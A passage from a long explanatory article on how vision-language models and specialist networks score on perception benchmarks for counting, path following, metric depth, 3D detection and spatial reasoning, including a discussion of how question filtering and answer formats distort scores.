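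The difference matters for Marcus's division of labour, in which networks would perceive and symbolic programs would reason. Here the network reasons about which program to write, and the program does part of the perceiving. The difference may not matter to someone who just wants the maze solved.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, tested models with and without code. Their benchmark, ActiveVision, has 17 tasks with five images each. Software first draws the exact geometry, and an image generator then redraws it as a realistic scene. For example, a tangle of loops becomes ropes on driftwood, and a chain of arrows becomes stones linked by footprints. In some tasks, models must count scattered items. In others, they must list the labels along a winding path or find the differences between two panels. The researchers designed the tasks so that no short description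 of the image contains the answer.

Three people averaged 96.1%, which also suggests that the redrawing rarely spoiled the answers. Without code, the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 items, or 10.6%, and got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. With the image removed it still solved 2. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 7 and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. With so few items, the ranking of the models is mostly noise, but their distance from the human score is not. (The test predates GPT-6 Astra.)

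The models counted too few items, and the shortfall grew as the images became more crowded. On three tasks that required listing the steps along a path, they usually went wrong within the first two steps and never completed a path correctly. When comparing panels, they tended to answer that nothing had changed. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning setting from lowest to highest improved its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, and cost almost a hundred times as much per item.

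People took 34 seconds per item on average. These tasks feel easy but take time, so models' failures on them do not contradict Ng's one-second rule. Psychologists have long thought that people follow a curve in steps. Pierre Jolicoeur and colleagues found in 1986 that people take longer to judge whether two marks lie on the same curve when the marks are further apart along it. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of repeated looking "active observation" and think that models lack it. Their results are consistent with that, but a model whose image tokens were too coarse might fail in a similar way.

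Letting the models work as agents that could write and run code raised Fable 5's score from 3.5% to 50.6% and GPT-5.5's from 10.6% to 37.6%. Most of the gain came on tasks that can be solved by cutting out a shape and measuring it. On the 25 path-following items, the GPT-5.5 agent solved one and the Fable 5 agent solved ten. No agent correctly counted the loops in a tangle.

The programs often failed because the images looked real. In one item the agent had to count the enclosed areas in a network of strands lying on cobblestones. For a connected network drawn without crossings, that number follows from the number of strands *E* and the number of junctions *V*:

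$$F = E - V + 1$$

The formula was right, but the program had confused some strands with cracks between the stones. It found 67 strands and 56 junctions, which gives 12 areas instead of the correct 10. In another item, a program treated a shadowed hedge as part of a maze's corridor. The agent looked at the resulting route, which ran through the hedge, and approved it. Checking a program's output takes some of the same visual skill the program was supposed to replace. The agents were also slow, taking 12 to 15 minutes per item, and each item cost between $2.74 and $7.63.

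### Counting and the selection of test items

Counting shows how much a score can depend on the choice of questions. In the study by Rasheed and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7 on counting, against 94.0 for people. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported 27.5% for the same model in November.

HumanSightBench has 2,876 questions. Su's team, mostly at ByteDance, kept a question only if three adults, working independently, each answered it correctly within 60 seconds. The team removed questions that could be answered without the image, then those that models already answered reliably. Astra had the highest overall score at 65.6%, ahead of Qwen 3.8-Max at 63.9%.

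Those percentages are also more generous than they look. Each model had three tries at every question, and one correct answer was enough. If a model has the same chance *p* of success on every question and the tries are independent, its score is

$$1 - (1 - p)^3$$

A score of 65.6% then corresponds to about 30% on a single try. In practice, some questions are much easier than others, so a model that succeeds once often succeeds again. Astra's accuracy on a single try must therefore lie between about 30% and 65.6%. For counting, the same calculation gives a range of about 10% to 27.5%.

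So the extra tries make the contrast with the 82.7 larger, and the removal of solved questions is the more likely reason for it. Let *a* be a model's accuracy on the original pool of questions and *k* the share of its correctly answered questions that survive the filter. If all the questions it got wrong stay in, its new accuracy is

$$a' = \frac{ka}{ka + (1 - a)}$$

A model that answers 827 of 1,000 counting questions correctly scores 82.7%. If the filter keeps 66 of the questions it got right (8%) and all 173 it got wrong, the same model scores 27.6% (66 out of 239). This only illustrates how strong the effect can be, because the two studies used different questions. The results for reading printed text show a similar contrast. Astra scored 98.1 in the study by Rasheed and colleagues, level with people, but 58.0% on HumanSightBench, even with three tries.

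The human check has the opposite effect. A question stays only if people get it right, so the human score on the finished test would be close to 100% whatever it was on the original pool. Su and colleagues don't report a human score. Together, the two filters would produce a wide gap between people and models even if the gap on ordinary questions were small. PerceptionBench has a milder version of the problem, because Su and colleagues say its questions target the ways models had failed on other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues describe no step that removed questions from BabyVision because models could answer them, so its 49.7% is easier to interpret.

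The 27.5% is still good evidence of a real weakness. Of the 131 counting questions in HumanSightBench, Astra got 95 wrong three times in a row, and three people had answered each of those correctly. Su and colleagues acknowledge that this can't show how often Astra would miscount things in everyday use. The 82.7 comes closer to measuring that, and even there Astra's error rate is almost three times the human one. But Rasheed and colleagues don't say which datasets went into the figure, and none of the counting sets on their list is a random sample of what people want counted.

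Filtering can also distort the ranking of models. Su and colleagues don't name the models they used to remove questions, and any model they used is at a disadvantage because the questions that were easy for it are gone. On the 25 line-tracing questions, Astra scored 84%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, scored 28%. The gap could reflect rapid progress on the kind of task that Gemini failed in January. It could also be partly an effect of the filter, if Su and colleagues screened questions with GPT-5.6 Sol but not with Astra.

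Some of the counting questions may not be easy for people either. One question is how many of the coloured rings in a crowded image have exactly the same colour as a marked one. The answer is 106, so to finish within the 60 seconds, a person would have to count nearly two matching rings a second while skipping the others. Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121.

Small error rates matter more in exact counting than in detection. A detector that misses one object in ten can still score about 90. But if a model handles each of 100 rings correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and don't cancel out, it gets the right total only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. Rasheed and colleagues found that tools improved Astra's counting at little extra cost, because it could keep an explicit record by marking each object and then counting the marks.

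## Measuring depth and shape in three dimensions

A detector's box gives an object's position in the photograph, but controlling a robot arm or a car requires knowing where the object is in the world. 3D scene understanding means working out the position, size and shape of objects and how they relate to each other, including parts the camera doesn't show. Much of it depends on metric depth, the distance from the camera to each visible point in real units such as metres. If the broad version of Marcus's claim is true, networks should be able to provide all of this information.

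### What a photograph leaves out

In the simplest model of a camera, light from each point in the scene travels in a straight line through a pinhole onto a flat sensor. By similar triangles, an object of height *H* at distance *Z* has an image of height

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

where *f* is the focal length, measured here in pixels. With *f* = 1000, an adult 1.8 m tall at a distance of 9 m is 1000 × 1.8 / 9 = 200 pixels high in the image. A child 0.9 m tall at 4.5 m is also 200 pixels high. The image height depends only on the ratio of *H* to *Z*, so it can't separate a small, near object from a large, distant one. This is called scale ambiguity, and it applies to whole scenes too. A perfect 1:12 model of a room, photographed from a twelfth of the distance, gives the same picture as the room.

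Estimating depth from a single picture is a different kind of problem from object detection. Anyone can check a box around a cup by looking at the picture, but they can't work out the distance to the cup without adding an assumption. The focal length is a second unknown, because a zoom lens can make a distant person as tall in the image as a near one.

### Cues that narrow the ambiguity

One such assumption is a known size. A viewer who recognises the figure as an adult and guesses a height of 1.7 m gets *Z* = 1000 × 1.7 / 200 = 8.5 m, which is 6% off. The cue fails on statues and toy cars. In *SAM 3D*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025) trace the idea in computer vision to Lawrence Roberts, who showed in 1963 that a program could recover an object's shape and position once it had recognised the object. Marcus separated naming things from grasping the space they occupy, but these two parts of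 perception aren't independent, because naming an object helps with measuring it.

Perspective gives another cue. On flat ground, if the camera is at height *C* and an object touches the ground *y* pixels below the horizon, its distance is

$$Z = \frac{fC}{y}$$

With the camera 1.5 m above the ground, the adult's feet appear 167 pixels below the horizon and the child's appear 333 pixels below it. A viewer can therefore easily tell the two apart, provided they know the camera's height.

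A second view replaces the assumption with a measurement. If two cameras are side by side, a distance *B* apart, a point shifts between their images by *d* = *fB*/*Z* pixels. With the cameras 10 cm apart, the adult shifts by 11 pixels and the child by 22, so their distances can be calculated without knowing what either of them is. The method gets less accurate with distance. Measuring the shift one pixel too small puts the child 0.2 m too far away and the adult 0.9 m. A single moving camera also provides several views, but if the distance it moved is unknown, the scale is still undetermined, because a camera moving a twelfth as far through the model room would record the same video.

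None of these cues shows the back of the sofa. Extra views reveal some hidden surfaces, but the viewer has to infer the rest from knowledge, such as the fact that most chairs have four legs. Often more than one shape fits what is visible. For example, a mug with its handle turned away looks just like a mug without one. SAM 3D therefore treats reconstruction as sampling from a probability distribution over shapes.

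### How a depth error affects the score

A 3D box has a centre, three dimensions and a rotation, and its IoU compares volumes instead of areas. This makes the score far more sensitive to errors in distance than the IoU of a box in an image.

Suppose a car 4 m long faces directly away from the camera, with its rear bumper 20 m away. A detector gets the car's size right but places it 10% too far away, at 22 m. In the image, the predicted car is 1/1.1 times as wide and as high as the real one, so if both are centred in the picture, the IoU is 1/1.1² ≈ 0.83. In three dimensions, the predicted box is shifted 2 m along the car's length, so the boxes share 2 m of length and together cover 6 m, for an IoU of 2/6 ≈ 0.33. The same 10% error is worse for small objects. For a mug 10 cm deep at a distance of 1 m, the predicted box would lie entirely outside the true one, and the IoU would be zero.

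Benchmarks allow for this with looser thresholds. Omni3D, a collection of six indoor and driving datasets, averages precision over ten IoU thresholds from 0.05 to 0.50, while COCO's range starts at 0.50. The car would count as correctly detected at six of Omni3D's ten thresholds. *LET-3D-AP* (2022) proposes a metric for camera-only detectors, on the grounds that depth errors turn otherwise reasonable boxes into false positives. The metric shifts each predicted box to correct its distance, up to a set tolerance, before computing the overlap. This is useful for comparing detectors, but driving still requires an accurate estimate of the car's position.

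Depth maps, which give a distance for every pixel, have their own measure. Absolute relative error is the average of each pixel's error divided by its true distance:

$$\text{AbsRel} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\hat{Z}_i - Z_i|}{Z_i}$$

A depth map with every distance 10% too large scores 0.10, and a map of zeros scores 1. Scores can exceed 1 because overestimates have no upper limit.

To evaluate a full reconstruction, researchers compare the reconstructed cloud of points with the true one. They average the distance from each reconstructed point to the nearest true point, do the same from each true point to the nearest reconstructed point, and average the two results to get the chamfer distance. Alternatively, they count a point as correct if it is within a threshold, such as 5 cm, of the nearest point in the other cloud, and compute precision, recall and F1 as for detection. A network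 that recovers only the front of a chair would have high precision but low recall.

### How geometry networks work

Older reconstruction software matched distinctive points between photographs, worked out the camera positions from the matches, and then filled in the surfaces. It still works well on richly textured scenes but has trouble with blank walls, shiny objects and large changes of viewpoint.

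DUSt3R, presented in 2024, replaced most of these steps with one transformer. It takes two photographs with no information about the cameras and outputs a point map, which gives the 3D coordinates of the surface seen at each pixel. The coordinates for both photographs use the same frame of reference, so depth and the cameras' relative position can be calculated from them. For more than two photographs, the software has to align the results from many pairs.

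*VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a network that processes a whole set of images in one pass. *VGGT-DP* (2025), which applies the network to robot control, lists the network's outputs as nine camera parameters per image, a depth map, a point map, and the tracks of points from one image to the next. According to *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026), the network's layers alternate between attention within each image, which handles local detail, and attention across all images, which combines the viewpoints.

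Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Anything 3*, simplified this further. Their network, from ByteDance, is a standard vision transformer that accepts any number of images, including just one. For each pixel it predicts a depth *D* and a ray, which consists of the camera's position **t** and a direction **d**. The point in space is then

$$\mathbf{P} = \mathbf{t} + D\,\mathbf{d}$$

On ETH3D, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes measured by laser, its reconstructions have an F1 of 79.0, compared with 57.2 for VGGT and 19.7 for DUSt3R.

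A separate version predicts depth in metres from one photograph. Because the zoom is unknown, training rescales every true depth to what it would be at a focal length of 300 pixels. A person 9 m away at *f* = 1000 and the same person 4.5 m away at *f* = 500 look equally tall, and both get the label 2.7. Users must supply the real focal length to convert the output back to metres. On five standard datasets, the average relative error ranges from 0.07 to 0.13.

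Errors of roughly 10% are impressive given what a single photograph leaves out. They count against Marcus's narrow claim that deep learning had mastered only categorisation, because estimating distances is a different task from naming objects, even if the network partly relies on recognising objects to get the scale.

SAM 3D, from Meta, predicts an object's hidden surfaces as well as its visible ones. It takes a photograph and an outline of one object, then predicts the object's position and a coarse shape on a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 cells. A second network adds finer shape and colour on all sides. In comparisons on real photographs, people preferred its objects to those of earlier systems by at least five to one. But on a new test of 1,000 objects, the average overlap in volume between its shapes and the reference shapes was only 0.23, compared with 0.15 for the best earlier system. Professional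 artists made the reference shapes from the same photographs, so for hidden surfaces the score measures agreement with an expert's guess, not with the actual object.

### Why 3D labels are scarce

Labelling shapes is much slower than drawing boxes. Chen, Chu and colleagues note that a skilled artist can take hours to model one object in 3D, and that most people can't do it at all. Most people can recognise a good model, though, so Meta's team had existing programs generate candidate shapes and asked annotators to choose among eight of them. The team sent some of the hardest cases to artists. This produced over three million shapes for almost a million images. As SAM 3D improved, it came to supply about 80% of the data. Although annotators can reject a shape that contradicts the photograph, they can't detect a plausible mistake on the object's hidden side.

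Measured distances usually come from lidar, which emits laser pulses and times their reflections. A pulse takes about 133 billionths of a second to reach a car 20 m away and return. Multiplying half that time by the speed of light gives the distance without any assumption about the car's size, so lidar removes the scale ambiguity. But lidar can't measure surfaces hidden behind other objects, and its measurements are sparse. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they land 7 cm apart at 20 m and 21 cm apart at 60 m, which leaves only a few points on a distant pedestrian.

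Computer-generated scenes have perfect labels, so developers use a great many of them. Adding up the training sets that Lin and colleagues list for the main version of Depth Anything 3 gives about 1.26 million scenes, of which about 95% are synthetic and just over 2% have lidar depth. (Most of the synthetic ones are single objects, and the network may not have seen all the sets equally often.)

Real depth measurements are also noisy and full of gaps. Lin's team therefore trained a "teacher" network on synthetic images only. The teacher predicts sharp depth maps for real photographs, but without a reliable scale, so the software rescales and shifts each map to fit the sensor's readings, ignoring outliers. It then trains the final network on the adjusted maps. In an experiment with a smaller network, leaving out the teacher's maps cut F1 from 47.0 to 16.0 on a synthetic indoor test that rewards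 fine detail, but slightly raised it on ETH3D.

### 3D detection and driving

*WildDet3D* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that puts 3D boxes around objects in a single photograph. The user names a category, points to an object or draws a 2D box around it. One part of the network, taken from SAM 3, recognises objects. Another estimates depth and can also use sensor readings if they are available. On the Omni3D benchmark, WildDet3D has an average precision of 34.2, compared with 30.0 for the best earlier detector that takes category names.

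WildDet3D takes depth as an optional input, so Huang and colleagues could test whether recognition or measurement limits its performance. On their own benchmark of everyday photographs, it had an AP of 22.6 when given only the category names. Supplying the correct 2D box for each object raised the AP to 24.8, while supplying depth raised it to 41.6. Finding the objects in the image was evidently not the main difficulty.

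This experiment has a weakness. The photographs come from COCO and similar collections, which contain no depth measurements. The "true" depth was therefore presumably another network's estimate, the same one that helped produce the labels, and agreeing with it would raise the score. A smaller test, on 383 images with depth measured by a pair of cameras, avoids the problem. There, WildDet3D received the correct 2D boxes from the start and still had an AP of only 7.5, which rose to 27.7 with the measured depth. (Both tests count a box as correct if its centre is close enough relative to the object's size, so the scores aren't comparable with those on Omni3D.)

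Driving should be easier in some respects, because the camera's height is fixed, vehicles stand on the road and their sizes vary little. WildDet3D has an AP of 37.0 on KITTI and 31.7 on nuScenes, the two driving datasets in Omni3D. Uni-MODE, an older detector in the same comparison, does better on nuScenes, with 36.0. Under a different scoring protocol, WildDet3D has an AP of 43.4 on Argoverse 2, a driving dataset it was not trained on, while the best earlier detector got 14.8.

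Oddly, depth measurements make almost no difference on the three driving datasets. AP falls slightly to 36.1 on KITTI, rises to 32.0 on nuScenes, and stays at 43.4 on Argoverse 2. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network's own depth estimates are already well calibrated for the Argoverse scenes. However, the average position error there is 0.714, where 0 is perfect, and the measurements reduce it only to 0.701. It seems at least as likely that the network makes poor use of depth readings on roads. These results also come from single images. Self-driving cars normally combine several cameras, and many add lidar, so the scores don't show how accurately such a car locates the traffic around it.

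### GPT-6 Astra against the specialists

Nothing so far involves a general-purpose model. Rasheed and colleagues included four 3D tasks in their comparison of six generalists.

| Task | Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Next-best generalist | Reference model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth estimation | Relative error (lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.82 (Muse Spark 1.3) | 0.44 (Depth Anything 3) | not given |
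| Reconstruction | Error (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.72 (Qwen 3.8-Max) | 0.61 (VGGT) | not given |
| 3D detection | AP | 17.3 | 13.8 (Fable 5) | 16.8 (WildDet3D) | not given |
| 3D grounding | Accuracy at IoU 0.25 | 73.8 | 63.1 (Fable 5) | 46.5 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 95.0 |

Astra is clearly worse than the specialists at measuring distance. Its error of 0.63 means its distances are wrong by 63% of the true value on average. Kimi K3 scored 1.00, the same as a map of zeros would, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen did worse. A few gross overestimates can dominate this average, so those maps may still have put near and far things in the right order.

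The specialist's error of 0.44 is puzzling, because Lin and colleagues reported errors of 0.10 on ETH3D and 0.13 on the indoor part of DIODE, the two depth datasets that Rasheed's team lists. Outdoor scenes from DIODE might explain the difference, or the team may have used a version of the network that doesn't output metres. A specialist can probably do better than 0.44, so the real gap could be considerably wider. The gap in reconstruction is probably understated too. Astra has 2.3 times the error of VGGT, but Depth Anything 3 is more accurate than VGGT on all five datasets in Lin's comparison when neither network is given the camera positions.

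Astra's difficulty may come partly from having to write out a depth map. Depth Anything 3 produces a number for every pixel, or over 250,000 for a 504 by 504 image, which is more than a language model can practically write. Astra instead either described surfaces and gave the depth of selected points, which software turned into a full map, or wrote code to generate the map. The resulting maps captured the broad layout but smoothed over edges and fine detail. These indirect methods would explain blurry boundaries better than they explain an average error of 63%.

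In 3D detection, Astra scores 17.3, close to the 16.8 reported for the specialist, WildDet3D. But Huang and colleagues report about twice that score for WildDet3D, 34.2, on Omni3D, the dataset Rasheed's team apparently used, and neither paper explains the difference. If the higher score applied to the same images, Astra would be far behind. Even 34.2 is modest given such lenient thresholds, so a model could match the specialist without having solved the task.

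Astra's 17.3 isn't directly comparable with its 89.1 for detection in flat images, because the 17.3 is an AP and the 89.1 is an F1, and the images and categories differ as well. The 72-point gap therefore doesn't measure the effect of adding the third dimension. A fair comparison would score detection of the same objects in two and three dimensions, and the experiments with WildDet3D come closer to doing this.

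With more reasoning, Astra's 3D detection improved to the specialist's reported level. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise an object but need further reasoning to estimate its position, size and orientation. That would make sense if Astra works partly from known sizes and perspective, as the formulas above allow. Although 3D detection counts as perception, a model can evidently do some of it by inference.

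The first three tasks have no human baseline, and people might not do well on them. Someone can pick up a mug without being able to say whether it is 60 or 75 cm away. So a model that does worse than a specialist model at metric depth doesn't necessarily see space less well than a person does.

The grounding task, which asks for a 3D box around whatever a phrase describes in an indoor scene, does have a human score. The original version of the test, *From Objects to Anywhere* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has 2,632 phrases covering 276 scanned scenes. Only 954 refer to whole objects, and 1,103 refer to spaces. Spaces and parts of objects were the hardest, and models built specifically for 3D grounding did poorly on spaces. Rasheed's team calls its reference model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a specialist, but it is an earlier generalist, so Astra's 27-point lead mainly shows how much generalists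 have improved. The team doesn't explain how much of the scans' measured geometry the models received, and having that geometry could make the task much easier than estimating depth from a photograph. The threshold is also loose enough that the misplaced car would pass. Even so, Astra fails on 26% of the phrases and people fail on 5%.

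## Answering questions about the layout of a scene

People often know how a room is arranged without knowing its measurements. Someone who has walked through a flat can usually say that the fridge is to the left of a person sitting on the sofa and facing the television, but might guess each distance wrong by a metre. A viewer who is shown images of the flat and asked where the fridge is has to infer the answer from them. Other questions of this kind are about what would be visible from another viewpoint, or whether an arrangement is possible.

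With a map of the room, the fridge question is simple arithmetic. If the person is at *P* and faces *Q*, and the object is at *R*, the sign of

$$s = (x_Q - x_P)(y_R - y_P) - (y_Q - y_P)(x_R - x_P)$$

gives the answer, with plus for left and minus for right. If the sofa is at (0, 0), the television at (0, 3) and the fridge at (−2, 1), then *s* = 0 × 1 − 3 × (−2) = 6, so the fridge is on the left. Shrinking the room to a twelfth of its size changes *s* but not its sign, so the scale ambiguity of photographs does no harm here. A model can be poor at metric depth and still answer correctly, as long as its map is roughly right and it uses the map.

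### VSI-Bench

*Thinking in Space* (2024) introduced VSI-Bench, the best-known test of this ability. The test has over 5,000 questions about 288 video tours of indoor spaces. The videos come from 3D scanning projects, so software could calculate most of the answers from the scans. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores on a smaller version of the test on its page *Multi-view global spatial scene understanding on VSI-Bench Tiny*.

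| Question type | Example | Answer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | How many chairs are there? | number | 94.3 |
| Absolute distance | How far is the bed from the desk? | number | 47.0 |
| Object size | How long is the sofa? | number | 60.4 |
| Room size | What is the floor area? | number | 45.9 |
| Relative distance | Which of these objects is closest to the stove? | choice | 94.7 |
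| Relative direction | Facing the television from the sofa, is the fridge on the left? | choice | 95.8 |
| Route planning | Which turns lead from the door to the sink? | choice | 95.8 |
| Appearance order | Which of these objects appeared first? | choice | 100 |

Multiple-choice answers are right or wrong. A numerical answer earns a tenth of a point for each of ten tolerances that its relative error stays within:

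$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{t \in \{0.05,\, 0.10,\, \ldots,\, 0.50\}} \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y} < t\right]$$

If the true distance is 4 m and the model answers 3.1 m, the error is 22.5%, which is within six of the tolerances, so the answer scores 0.6.

The best model in the original study, Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 45.4, while people averaged 79.2. Asking models to reason step by step in words didn't help. Models judged relative distance better when they first placed the objects on a small grid, called a "cognitive map", and then answered from the grid. The maps were fairly accurate for objects close to each other and less so for objects far apart. *Thinking in Space* concludes that models form local pictures of a space and that spatial reasoning is the main limit on their performance.

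The human average of 79.2 is an odd target. People average 96.6 on the four multiple-choice types but only 61.9 on the four numerical ones, because they are bad at estimating distances and floor areas. A model that scored 90 on every numerical type and 70 on every multiple-choice type would average 80 and exceed the human average, even though it would be much worse than people at working out where things are relative to each other.

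Training on spatial questions raised scores quickly. Largely the same team trained Cambrian-S, a small model, on 590,000 such questions, and it reached 67.5 in late 2025. Cambrian-S did badly on tests in which the team joined recordings into much longer videos and asked models to keep count of objects across many rooms, or to recall the order in which odd items had appeared. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, 2026) describes similar training on about eight million examples, which gave the best results of its time on VSI-Bench and four other spatial benchmarks.

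Wizwand's *Visual Spatial Intelligence on VSI* shows the effect of this sort of training. In March 2026 it listed a score of 63.3 for ACE-Brain-0-8B, a small model built for robots, and 47.8 for the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also listed 43.6 for GPT-4o, which scored 34.0 in the original study, so scores collected from different papers aren't closely comparable. In early June the top VSI-Bench entry on Wizwand's *spatial reasoning* page was still the human score.

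The newest models may have come closer to human performance. Rasheed and colleagues report video understanding scores of 75.6 for Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.3 for GPT-6 Astra, against 82.6 for people. But these scores cover more than VSI-Bench. They are probably averages of VSI-Bench and MMVU, a set of videos that require expert knowledge, because the reference models are Cambrian-S and an older OpenAI model tested on MMVU. Astra has no separate VSI-Bench score.

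A model can also earn some credit on VSI-Bench without watching the video. Most sofas are about two metres long, and a model that answers 185 cm for every sofa scores 0.9 on a 200 cm one. In 2025 Ellis Brown and colleagues, some of whom had built the benchmark, trained a model on similar questions without the videos, and its score rose substantially. They then released a version of VSI-Bench with many of the guessable questions removed. Part of any gain from spatial training may therefore come from learning what rooms are usually like. That knowledge is useful, and people have it too, but it doesn't help in a room with an unusual layout.

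### Questions that need several views

A stricter test for a map is to show a model a few photographs that each cover part of a scene, then ask a question that can't be answered from any one of them. MindCube, which Qineng Wang and colleagues released in 2025, does this with questions such as what is behind the viewer in the second picture. Most models did little better than chance at first. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as showing that extra in-between views hardly helped, whereas letting a model reason freely or draw a map helped a lot. Training a small model to draw the map and then reason from it raised its accuracy from 37.8% to 60.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 70.7%.

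Yang (2026), in *MMSI-Bench*, reports an even wider gap on another set of multi-image questions, with GPT-5 scoring 40% and people 97%. Typical mistakes included misidentifying an object, failing to match the parts of the scene that two images share, and losing track of directions when the viewpoint changed. *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* pools nearly 20 datasets and similarly finds that models were competent at basic perceptual tasks but weak at making numerical estimates and combining views.

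Astra does far better than that. In the study by Rasheed and colleagues, it scored 89.6 on 3D and multiview reasoning, compared with 94.1 for people and between 66.8 and 77.2 for the other five models. On two-dimensional spatial reasoning, Astra scored 96.0, people scored 95.8, and the other models scored between 79.3 and 89.1. The study's datasets include MindCube and MMSI-Bench, which presumably contribute to the 3D score, though the paper doesn't say how it combined the datasets. The study took its human scores from the original benchmarks rather than testing people alongside the models.

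Astra needed a high reasoning setting to match people in two dimensions. In three dimensions it still made nearly twice as many errors as people, 10.4% against 5.9%. Even so, an average score close to 90 is hard to reconcile with the view that deep learning can name objects but can't work out how they are arranged.

### BedBench

BedBench, a benchmark from October 2026, seems to show the opposite. It has 13 tasks, most of them about objects built from 10 to 15 coloured cubes. Software draws each object from two opposite sides, so the exact answer is always known. In the most revealing task, the model must count the cubes of each colour in a palette of twelve, and the answer counts as correct only if every number is right.

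Of 30 volunteers who each did this for one object, 28 (93.3%) succeeded. The best of 16 models, Google's open model Gemma4-31B, got 7.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 6%, GPT-5 got 3%, and nobody tested GPT-6 Astra. With so few volunteers, the human figure could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 98%, but even 79% is far above the best model's score.

This gap is the widest of the 13. Averaged over all the tasks, people scored 70.0 and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 51.5. Models did better than people at judging whether an object would fit in a box (91.6% for the best model, 73.3% for people). People could seldom list exactly how two objects differed.

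The exact scoring accounts for some of the gap. The objects have about eight colours each, so a model that counted each colour correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of objects completely right. But the models' individual counts were also poor. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the model the designers studied most closely, gave the correct count for only 48% of the colours present and got 3.0% of objects completely right. Asking it about one colour at a time didn't help.

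To test whether counting was the problem, the designers redrew the same blocks as separate flat tiles, with the same colours and almost the same instructions. Qwen's exact score rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. In most of the remaining mistakes, it called a single gold tile yellow. If gold and yellow count as one colour, Qwen scores 89.8% on the tiles and 6.0% on the 3D objects. So the model can count colours and report twelve numbers in the required format, but it has trouble when the blocks form a solid object.

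One likely reason is double counting. The objects have 11.4 blocks on average, and Qwen's counts add up to 14.9 for the 3D pictures and 11.5 for the tiles. A block visible from both sides appears in both pictures, and a model that doesn't match the views will count it twice. The designers didn't test this explanation directly. The flat tiles also remove overlaps between blocks and change the layout, so the experiment can't separate those effects from the difficulty of combining views.

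### Whether the information reaches the language model

BedBench also examined whether Qwen's image tokens lacked the colour counts or its later layers failed to use them. With Qwen's image encoder frozen, a probe (a small separate network) learned to predict the colour counts from the image tokens that enter the language model. After training on 800 objects, the probe got every count right on 65.0% of the test objects, compared with 3.0% for Qwen itself.

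So most of the information reaches the language model, but it may not be easy to read, since the probe needed 800 labelled examples to learn where it is. An earlier kind of probe, which averaged the tokens of each view and trained on far fewer objects, hardly ever recovered the full counts.

The designers next trained the language part of Qwen on 800 objects and left the encoder unchanged. Qwen's score rose to 68.6%, close to the probe's. The similar scores suggest that Qwen hadn't learned to extract these counts before this training, and that the failure isn't a fixed limit of this kind of network.

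The trained model still didn't consistently use what it had learned. The most common colour can be read off a list of counts, but when the designers asked for it directly, the model was right only 35.0% of the time. Even on objects where it had just given a perfect list, it was right only 40.8% of the time. When they gave it its own correct list as text, it was right 99.4% of the time. The model can evidently count the colours and compare the counts, but it usually doesn't combine the two steps when it answers from the pictures.

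People weren't entirely consistent either. Of the 30 volunteers, 28 got a full list right, but only 23 correctly named the most common colours. However, they saw different objects in the two tasks, and ties between colours may have made the question about the most common ones confusing.

Guo and colleagues took another approach to separating perception from reasoning. They described scenes in words, with distances and angles, and asked nearly 3,900 questions about them. People averaged 74.4%, and the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 59.5%. The model was slightly ahead of people on describing a scene from someone else's position (72.7% against 71.2%) and well ahead on working out how things had moved. It was far behind on the overall layout of a scene (44.5% against 80.0%) and on mental rotation (45% against 68%). Poor perception can't explain those errors, since the text supplied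 the information. However, reading a scene as a list of distances and angles is unnatural for people, so their scores probably understate how well they reason about a room they can see.

These results make the distinction between perception and cognition hard to apply. Matching blocks between two views would normally count as perception, and picking the largest of several numbers as cognition. Qwen picks the largest number well when given the numbers as text, and it learns to do much of the matching with a modest amount of training.

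### How both sets of scores can be right

The difference between Astra's 89.6 and another model's 7.2% on BedBench can't be due only to Astra being newer and better, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores also differed widely between the two tests. For Gemini, the difference must come from the tests, since the model was the same. It scored 66.8 on 3D and multiview reasoning in the study by Rasheed and colleagues and 6% on the colour counts, while people scored above 93 on both.

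The questions in MindCube and MMSI-Bench mostly ask for one relation and offer a few possible answers, so a model can often find the right one from a rough map or by guessing. The colour counts require a complete and exact inventory, so guessing is useless. BedBench also shows how much the format matters. Its designers turned an open-ended question about the total number of blocks into a multiple-choice question whose right answer was always the third option. The open models' accuracy rose by 39 points on average. With the pictures removed, Gemma4-31B scored 100% by always choosing the third option. Published benchmarks normally shuffle their options, but the experiment is a good reason to check how a model does without the images before treating its score as evidence of spatial understanding.

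Results also depend on how new the model is. Astra scores almost 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same multiview questions, and it might also do much better on BedBench, especially if it can write code to keep track of the blocks. But it scored 27.5% on the counting questions in HumanSightBench, even with three tries, which suggests that exact counts are still difficult for it. On this evidence, the best model is now close to people at answering single questions about a layout, but nobody has shown that it can reliably report a whole layout.

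### Spotting an impossible scene

A model that accurately represents the layout of a scene should notice when two pictures of it are inconsistent. Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026) tested this in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, using photorealistic computer-generated interiors. They took three views of each room and chose an object visible in all of them, such as a chair. They erased the chair from the second view, filled in the background, and pasted in the chair as it looks from the third. Someone who compares the first view with the altered one will see that the chair, unlike the rest of the room, has turned by the wrong amount for the camera's movement.

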